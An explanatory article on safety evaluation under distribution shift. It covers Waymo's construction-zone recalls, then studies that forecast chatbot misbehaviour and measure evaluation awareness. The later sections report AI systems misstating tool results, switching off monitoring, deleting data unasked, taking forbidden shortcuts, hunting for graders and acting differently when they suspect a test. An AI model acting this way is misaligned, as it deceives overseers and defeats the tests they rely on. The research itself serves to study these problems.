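Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The following spring, some of its cars drove into construction zones. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix and entered planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or done both.

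Waymo stopped freeway rides and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. The update helped the cars recognise construction zones, gave these zones a higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 6 November another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The DMV's spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the repeated entries into construction zones made Waymo's driverless freeway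 operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, its second nationwide pause of the year. On 19 November it filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy.

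The 82% figure is consistent with all of this because it counts injury crashes on city streets. A car that drives dangerously through a construction zone without hitting anyone does not add to that count.

The events also show that a system's past record provides little evidence about a fix. Updating the software changes the system, so evidence about its behaviour in closed lanes must be gathered again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar case, in which cars stopped for a school bus, then moved off before it had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025. A year later, the regulator began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This does not prove that the update had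 no effect, because it is a count rather than a rate, and a growing fleet passes more buses.

### The interval for one road type

A made-up fleet shows how a precise overall rate can conceal a very imprecise one. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The fleet has driven 200 million miles, of which 1% were on freeways, and has had 200 injury crashes:

| Roads | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
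| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.87 to 1.15 |
| City streets | 198 | 198 | 1.00 | 0.87 to 1.15 |
| Freeways | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.12 to 3.61 |

The interval for freeways is about twelve times as wide as the overall one. This hardly matters while freeways supply 1% of the miles. But suppose the company expands until they supply 40%. The overall rate is then:

0.6 × street rate + 0.4 × freeway rate

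The best estimate is still 1.00, but even if the street rate is exactly 1.00, uncertainty about the freeway rate means the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.65 to 2.04. The old interval of 0.87 to 1.15 was correct for the old mix of roads.

A comparison with human drivers is even less certain. Suppose they have 4 injury crashes per million miles on streets and 1.5 on freeways. The fleet's rate is clearly lower on streets, by about 75%, but on freeways it could be anywhere from 92% lower to 141% higher. Even if the fleet had had no freeway crashes, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.5, the same as the human rate. With 20 crashes in 20 million freeway miles, the interval for the fleet's rate would narrow to 0.61 to 1.54.

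Suppose that one freeway mile in a thousand passes a lane closure. The fleet has driven 2,000 such miles. Even if it crashes on those miles 100 times as often as elsewhere, the expected number of crashes is only 0.2, so its record probably contains none. After the expansion, another 200 million miles would include 80,000 miles past closures, and the expected number of crashes on them would be 8 at the same rate.

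These intervals also assume that crashes are independent, which is doubtful for a fleet whose cars, unlike human drivers, all run the same software and can all receive the same faulty update overnight. Seven of Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day. If crashes came in batches of seven, the uncertainty in a rate based on many crashes would be about 2.6 (the square root of seven) times as large.

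### The operating domain

Engineers classify Waymo's cars as Level 4, which means that they can drive without human supervision, but only in specified conditions. These conditions are called the operating domain, or formally the operational design domain, and can include the area, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Regulators and passengers can use a published operating domain to see which distribution the developer's safety claim covers. A claim for city streets in dry weather, for example, does not cover a snowy freeway.

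Regulators use a car's operational design domain to decide what a company must test. A 2025 draft rule from the California DMV would have required 25,000 test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain" before a company could amend its deployment permit. The rules the department approved in April 2026 require 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for light vehicles, along with a structured safety case, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

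Fifty thousand miles of testing is far too little to measure a crash rate. A fleet with the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would cover that distance without an injury crash about 83% of the time. Test miles can expose frequent faults, but most of the evidence about injuries has to come from elsewhere in the safety case.

An operating domain also describes a distribution incompletely, because it lists the conditions that may occur but not their frequencies. In November 2025, California enlarged Waymo's permitted area to include the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported. The new map did not show how many miles the cars would drive in each place. Two fleets with the same domain could have very different crash rates if one drives mostly at night and the other does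 not.

The listed conditions are broad, too. A domain that includes freeways also includes roadworks, police traffic breaks and debris, unless someone writes an exclusion. An exclusion works only if the company knows about the condition in advance or the car recognises it on the road. The Phoenix closures were planned, so the cars' maps could have included them. For unplanned closures, a car needs something like out-of-distribution detection and a suitable response to what it detects.

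A flood in April 2026 shows why a car's response to a detected hazard matters. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo narrowed the cars' approved scope of operation, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding.

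A company that lacks evidence about some condition can collect more, or it can stop its cars from driving in that condition. Excluding the condition quickly restores overlap between the test and deployment distributions and protects people immediately, but in this case the company discovered that it needed the exclusion only after a car had driven into the water.

### Safety standards and unknown hazards

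ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, is one of two standards that address hazards developers have not yet thought of. It covers harm that occurs when no part is broken but the system's design can't cope with a situation. It divides driving situations according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can test the known hazardous situations directly. To find unknown ones, they use methods such as long drives in varied conditions and randomised simulations, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also keep searching for unknown hazards after the system is released.

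Roadworks are a familiar hazard, but before April Waymo apparently did not know how its software would weigh a row of cones against other dangers. The problem was known by November, so the Burlingame closure was a failure to control a known hazard, even if its layout was new in some way.

UL 4600, a standard first published by Underwriters Laboratories in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole system but does not set a maximum crash rate. Developers must attach measurable indicators to the claims in their safety case and monitor them in use. For example, the claim that cars stay out of closed freeway lanes could have a limit on entries per million freeway miles. If the cars exceed that limit, something in the safety case is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. Waymo's cars made at least 13 such entries between 11 April and 18 May, so this indicator could have shown the problem long before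 the crash statistics did.

An indicator can't count a kind of event that nobody has defined, but a developer can estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method that estimates this chance as the share of recorded incidents that are the only one of their kind. If 10 of 50 recorded incidents are one of a kind, the chance is about 20%. The method assumes that future incidents come from the same mix of conditions as past ones, so the estimate is likely to be too low for a fleet that is about to drive on freeways or in snow for the first time.

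## Forecasting a chatbot's misbehaviour from past conversations

A company about to release a new chatbot can't observe how people will use it, but it has records of how they used the previous one. OpenAI uses these records in a method called deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had new models answer old conversations, counted the bad replies and later compared the counts with what happened in actual use.

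### Why difficult prompts do not give failure rates

Developers usually test a chatbot's safety with prompts chosen to provoke misbehaviour. One of OpenAI's standard tests uses real prompts that earlier models answered badly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and risks, describes this test as "deliberately created to be difficult" and warns that its error rates do not represent average use.

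Williams and colleagues published figures that show how large the difference is. The table gives results for GPT-5.4, a model that OpenAI released in March 2026:

| Kind of content | Unsafe replies to difficult prompts | Unsafe replies in actual use, per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |
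| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

For sexual content, the failure rate on difficult prompts was about 60 times the rate in actual use, but for violence it was more than 1,200 times as high. No single factor converts one rate into the other, and the categories also rank differently on the two rates. Reweighting the difficult prompts would not help, because they include almost none of the ordinary requests that make up most of a chatbot's use. They also reflect the weaknesses of earlier models, and a new model may have different ones.

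Difficult prompts are still useful for checking how a model handles dangerous requests that a random sample of conversations would hardly ever contain.

### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
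3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each, and have another model grade the replies. If 20 of 100,000 replies contain hateful content, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After the release, grade real conversations by the same instructions and compare the results with the forecasts.

The method replaces a hand-picked test distribution with one that should resemble the deployment distribution if people use the new model much as they used the old one. It simulates only one reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated longer exchanges in early experiments.

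The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Software first removed identifying information. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which 11 concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations and nine concerned the model's own conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

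For GPT-5.4 they preregistered their hypotheses, publicly filing the forecasts and statistical tests in advance. They predicted simulation would beat two simpler methods. One assumed that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The other converted results on difficult prompts into rates, using the relationship between the two in earlier models. They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

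The GPT-5.4 forecasts were preregistered, but the final versions were filed after the model's release. The researchers filed the first versions on 6 March, before the release, then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the results from actual use until the next day, so the final forecasts were still blind to the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

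### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Knowing whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common helps developers decide whether to release a model. Williams and colleagues could compare forecasts from simulation with forecasts from difficult prompts in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of content at three releases. In 13 of these cases, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

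Three of the six misses for difficult prompts concerned extremism, where every model had scored 0%, so the test could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. Without extremism, simulation would be right in nine out of ten cases and difficult prompts in seven. In the 14 cases where rates changed less, simulation was right eight times and difficult prompts nine times, so neither was much better than chance.

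Forecasting the actual rates is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or about 7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that and others much worse (rates per 100,000 replies):

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
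| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

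In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. In 700,000 replies, that would mean about 250 cases instead of the predicted 12, far more than chance could explain. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

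Overall, simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. The preregistered test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual count. If a forecast gives a probability p and K of N real replies show the misbehaviour, the score is:

−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better. For calculator hacking, the forecast of 1.7 scores about 388 per 100,000 replies, while GPT-5.2's old rate of 11.0 scores about 332. Simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better).

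That average depends heavily on the first row and last two rows of the table, because the score gives most weight to large errors on common misbehaviour. An early version of the analysis favoured simulation, though not by a statistically significant margin. It contained a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of stating untruths at 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this one number reversed the result.

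Williams and colleagues point out that simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 cases where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they had changed less. This difference is partly built into the comparison, since assuming no change is bound to work well where little changed. A developer also can't tell before the release which rates will change by that much.

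The comparison with difficult prompts was more favourable to simulation, which forecast rates better for six of nine kinds of content and had a better average score (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this hypothesis as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the competing forecasts after seeing the results. With the original competing forecasts, made before the release, simulation's advantage could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

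Their automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations found none. Any kind that occurred in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies would have appeared about 20 times in the sample, and almost certainly at least ten times. We can conclude that the search missed nothing that common only if it detects every kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times or more. The evidence that it does is thin. The only example is calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour that was new in GPT-5.1 and that the search would have found in a simulation of that model.

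### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because users' conversations change, so the old ones no longer represent what people ask. It can also fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Even if the conversations are still representative, the model may receive different search results, or a different technical setup may affect its replies.

Williams and colleagues separated the two after the release by running another simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Call the resulting rate S. Then:

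forecast / actual rate = (forecast / S) × (S / actual rate)

The first ratio compares two simulations of the same model in the same environment, so it reflects only the change in conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversations, so it reflects only the environment. If the forecast is 10, S is 8 and the actual rate is 16, the change in conversations made the forecast 25% too high and the environment made it 50% too low. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is 10/16 of the actual rate. That is too low by a factor of 1.6, compared with a factor of 2 from the environment alone.

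The environment caused the largest errors, including most of the miss on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the real product's. They have since fixed this.

This is encouraging because a developer can look for environment errors before a release by simulating the current model and comparing the result with its real conversations. The developer can't check in the same way whether future conversations will differ from past ones. The finding comes from successive versions of one product with similar uses, and a bigger change in the product could make the error from changes in conversations dominate.

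Even with the same model in use, some rates varied from week to week, often by more than the difference between one model and the next. Updates to the product's instructions may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones would probably give better forecasts.

### Simulated tools for agents

The environment matters most for agents, models that act through tools, for example by editing files or running programs. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and websites that may have since changed. Recreating that environment exactly is often impractical, and giving an untested model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

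Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the second model four aids:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated tool call gets the same result
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses
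- access to network services that allowed it to read but not change anything

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge (also a language model) the real and simulated continuations of a task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A different judge might still find clues, because the researchers had improved the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, though they had also strengthened the judge.

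OpenAI later used the method on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. On 54,218 past Codex tasks, an automated monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra, such as switching off monitoring or deleting data without asking, and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra improved on Sol in tasks of this kind. The absolute rate is less certain, since a count of 34 has a 95% interval of about 24 to 48 even if the monitor and the simulation are perfect. The simulation was also less realistic than before. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 42.6% of cases.

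### How often models recognise a simulation

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. To measure how easily models detect tests, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 whole conversations and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, many of which involved homework or users trying out the model, and 5.1% of simulated ones.

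They also searched the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. In real conversations, 0.12% of replies involved reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor the model. In conventional tests, the share ranged from 0.84% to 76%. Explicit statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of replies in real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of replies in conventional tests. In simulated conversations, both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

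The results for Astra's coding tasks were less clear. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original records. Because those records came from a mix of models, Astra's higher rate may reflect its own tendency to suspect tests as well as flaws in the simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this method misses any suspicion a model did not write down.

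### What outsiders can estimate from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues had three newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in actual use. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private data. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given kind of misbehaviour, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

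Old conversations can also reveal faults that only newer models have. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at similar rates on WildChat and in actual use, although the behaviour was not known when the WildChat conversations took place. Across five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish common faults from very rare ones, but usually not accurate enough to tell whether a rate will double.

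The estimates were worst for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, such as false claims to have completed work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such short conversations are poor substitutes for the tasks people now give to agents. This is the same lack of overlap that makes reweighting fail.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misconduct by the model from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew much more for concealed uncertainty, which a grader can hardly recognise without knowing how sure the model was.

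Public conversations can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four laboratories answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, a tool that stages artificial high-stakes situations. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings almost matched (a rank correlation of 0.97). This may be because ordinary conversations reveal how a model would behave when more is at stake. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts. The correlation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Rankings can also match when failure rates differ, as they did when classifiers were retested on new ImageNet pictures.

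### New uses, graders' errors and unknown users

Replaying old conversations can't show how a model will respond to requests nobody has made yet. For example, if a new chatbot can make purchases and the old one could not, the old conversations will contain few instructions to buy things. Williams and colleagues say their results should not be taken as evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what models can do. Their sample also left out business customers, programs that use the model directly, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts do not cover those uses.

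Forecasts also depend on the grader's accuracy. Suppose a kind of misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches all of these but also wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000. It will report about 20 per 100,000, twice the true rate. The check after the release would not reveal the error, because the same grader would also report about 20 per 100,000 in real conversations, matching the forecast. The grader could also undercount misbehaviour if a model leaves no sign of it in its reasoning, since several of the 20 categories rely on the chain of thought to establish what the model knew.

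Whether a reply is safe may depend on information that isn't in the conversation. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked professionals to describe imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, depending on factors such as debt, isolation or chronic illness. A language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without information about the user and once with the client's description.

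Without the description, the answers scored about 5, which the scale defines as safe. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe, while for clients with low vulnerability they scored 5 to 6. Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five personal details to the question. Neither the details that users said they were most likely to mention nor those that professionals considered most relevant closed the gap.

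The exact scores deserve little weight, because the researchers did not check the rating model against human experts, and telling the model that a client is vulnerable may by itself make its ratings harsher. But the underlying problem is real. If a chatbot becomes popular with people in debt, they may ask the same questions as earlier users and get the same answers, but more of those answers will be harmful to them. A grader who sees only the text can't detect this concept shift.

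### Estimating rare harms

Simulation is also a poor way to find rare events. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at events that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen hundreds of times in a service with billions of conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest, as future work, sampling dangerous conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 concerns weapons, and that the model gives seriously harmful help in one in 1,000 of those, so the overall rate is one in a million. A random sample of a million conversations contains, on average, one harmful reply, which is too few for a useful estimate. If half the sample concerns weapons instead, it contains about 500 harmful replies. Weapons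 conversations are now 500 times as common as in real use, so each harmful reply counts as 1/500. The estimate is still one in a million, but its margin of error is only about 9%.

This works only for dangers the sampler knows to look for. If the other 500,000 conversations contain no harmful replies, the rate among them could still be as high as 6 per million by the rule of three, several times the estimate for weapons. A random sample of the same size would have halved that limit, because it would have included twice as many ordinary conversations.

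Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe reply thousands of times and a harmful one once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to small models with publicly available weights. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of them produced at least one harmful reply.

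Sampling on that scale is expensive, so Angell and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to replies:

1. Create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful replies.
2. Have this version answer the request several hundred times, and let another model judge which replies are harmful.
3. Weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.
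4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of replies.

Suppose that 10 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and that each harmful reply is 200 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original. The estimated rate of harmful replies for the original is then 10 × (1/200) / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, asking the original model 500 times would produce no harmful replies about 95% of the time. In practice the weights vary from reply to reply, and a few very large ones can make the estimate unreliable. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the unsafe version with the original, or by switching to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

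They also found that small changes in wording can change the risk enormously. For the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million. When the question asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%. A safety test that includes only the first wording gives almost no information about the risk when users choose the second.

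The remedy is to estimate the risk for many requests and then calculate the highest risk likely among a larger number. If a share s of requests has a risk above some level, the chance of meeting at least one of them among n new requests is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. When s is one in 1,000, that chance is 63% for 1,000 requests and nearly 100% for 10,000. Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they had divided the requests at random, so both parts came from the same distribution. They say that estimating the risk for requests from ordinary use would be a valuable next step. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside assessors of commercial chatbots rarely have.

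## Models that behave differently in tests and in use

Unlike an image classifier, a chatbot can sometimes detect that it is being tested, because tests often contain exam-style questions, oddly convenient tools or search results that look fake. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The signs of a test are part of the input, so their absence in real use is a covariate shift. The model may detect this difference between test and use better than the assessor does, and change its behaviour accordingly.

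### Signs of a test and the loss of overlap

Suppose an assessor runs 1,000 tests, of which 99% carry signs of testing that the model recognises, while real use carries almost none. Only ten tests resemble ordinary use. If the model fails 0.1% of the time when it sees the signs and 5% of the time when it doesn't, the assessor should expect one or two failures in 1,000 tests, although the failure rate in use is close to 5%. There is a 60% chance that the model passes all ten tests that resemble ordinary use, and ten passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

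Reweighting could in principle correct the estimate by giving those ten tests nearly all the weight, but the assessor would have to know which ten they were, and nobody has a complete list of the signs a model uses to recognize a test. If every test carries some sign, there is no overlap between tests and use, and reweighting cannot correct the estimate.

A model may also recognise a test and behave exactly as it would otherwise. Let a_T be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, and a_D the share of real tasks in which it does. Let f_s be its failure rate when it suspects a test and f_n its failure rate when it does not. If the tasks are otherwise alike:

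Failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (a_T − a_D) × (f_n − f_s)

For example, if the model suspects it is being tested in 40% of tests and in no real tasks, and fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't, its failure rate is 3.4% in tests and 5% in use. The gap closes if tests are as convincing as real use, which makes the first bracket zero. It also closes if suspicion makes no difference to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks its models for it in Claude's constitution, which describes how they should behave. If suspicion makes a model fail more often, the gap changes sign and the tests make the model look worse than it is.

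### Agents that did better in real use

OpenAI found a gap of that last kind in November 2026. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models working as agents on long tasks. During a task, the agent comes across something that may matter for safety, such as a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and has to decide how to respond. Hsu and Arnesen matched decisions in tests with decisions in real use that depended on a comparable distinction, then compared the success rates. Hypothetically, they might match a test of whether an agent stops at a locked folder or looks for a way around the lock with real tasks in which an agent ran into a similar restriction.

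All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. To find out whether these ideas affected behaviour, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the right objective or a wrong one shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

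This suggests that the lower scores may come from agents that mistake a test for a measure of persistence and push past restrictions they would respect in ordinary work. The intervention is better evidence for this than the pattern across models, because there are only six models and they differ in many other ways. But the intervention shows only that a stated objective can change test results, and wrong guesses about what a test measures may not explain the whole gap. The tests may also be harder than real use. If their warnings are easier to overlook, even an agent that never suspects a test will score lower.

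A score that understates a model's safety can mislead a developer who trains the next model to score higher. That model might learn only what the test measures, which would raise the score without changing the model's behaviour in use.

### Models that behave better when they suspect a test

Other experiments point in the opposite direction. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes experiments in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they deleted passages in which o3 had written that it might be in a test, and less common when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. The inserted passages came from o3's own reasoning in other runs, so they did not introduce an unfamiliar style.

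Both changes clearly affected the misbehaviour, but neither switched it completely on or off. Hobbhahn suggests that several considerations may affect a model's behaviour at once, or that deleting the visible words does not remove the underlying suspicion.

Anthropic looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, that had become more prominent during alignment training. Some of them concerned fake or suspicious content. When Anthropic suppressed these features, the model voiced less suspicion that it was being tested and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn thinks this is what we would expect if the model behaves better because it suspects a test, but he says that questions about causation remain. One is whether such a feature has other functions. If it also makes the model wary of manipulative requests, suppressing it could increase misbehaviour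 without affecting any belief about being tested.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one sentence to a prompt can change how a model behaves. The test was a honeypot, a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the prompt began "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

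The follow-up is more worrying for anyone who relies on honeypots. On a larger set, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a programming task with accidental flaws and no deliberate trap, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, the threefold improvement applies mostly to tasks that look like traps. The evidence comes from a couple of days' work and one ordinary task, and peralice calls it all very tentative.

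### Guessing what a test rewards

These results are compatible if models respond to what they guess a test rewards. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya call such reasoning metagaming, which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the scenario. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge that their characters don't have. Metagaming can also occur in real use, for instance if a model follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch a violation.

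A metagaming model can guess wrong about what a test rewards. In a test of whether it will refuse a dangerous instruction, for example, the model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly expect a reward for following instructions, and so fail. If it had guessed correctly, it would have passed, regardless of what it would do in real use.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced this reasoning through a part of o3's training that rewarded the model for solving difficult tasks and came before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also began searching its files for the program that would grade it. In one scenario, the model fills in a private survey about its wishes for future upgrades, then has to give a copy to a safety board that may deny them. As training went on, the model considered a wider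 range of ideas about what the scenario rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

The reasoning depended on the scenario's incentives as well as its appearance. One version of another test included information that a high score would block the model's release, and several measures of evaluation awareness rose significantly during training on it. They did not rise significantly when the information was that a low score would block release.

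On this account, naming the right objective improves behaviour in a test because the model no longer has to guess it. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour both announced a test and said that the test measured behaviour. This result therefore does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that announcing a test alone had no significant effect.

The results could also point in opposite directions because the experiments differed. Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with real use, while the others altered something within a test. The kind of task may matter too. The desired response is easy to guess when a scenario invites a model to falsify a log, but the right response to an obstacle in a long programming task could be to stop or to find another route. Settling the question would require running both kinds of experiment on the same models and tasks.

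Because the gaps run in different directions, an assessor can't apply a correction measured on one test to another. An average gap of zero would not be reassuring either, since one score could be ten points too high and another ten points too low.

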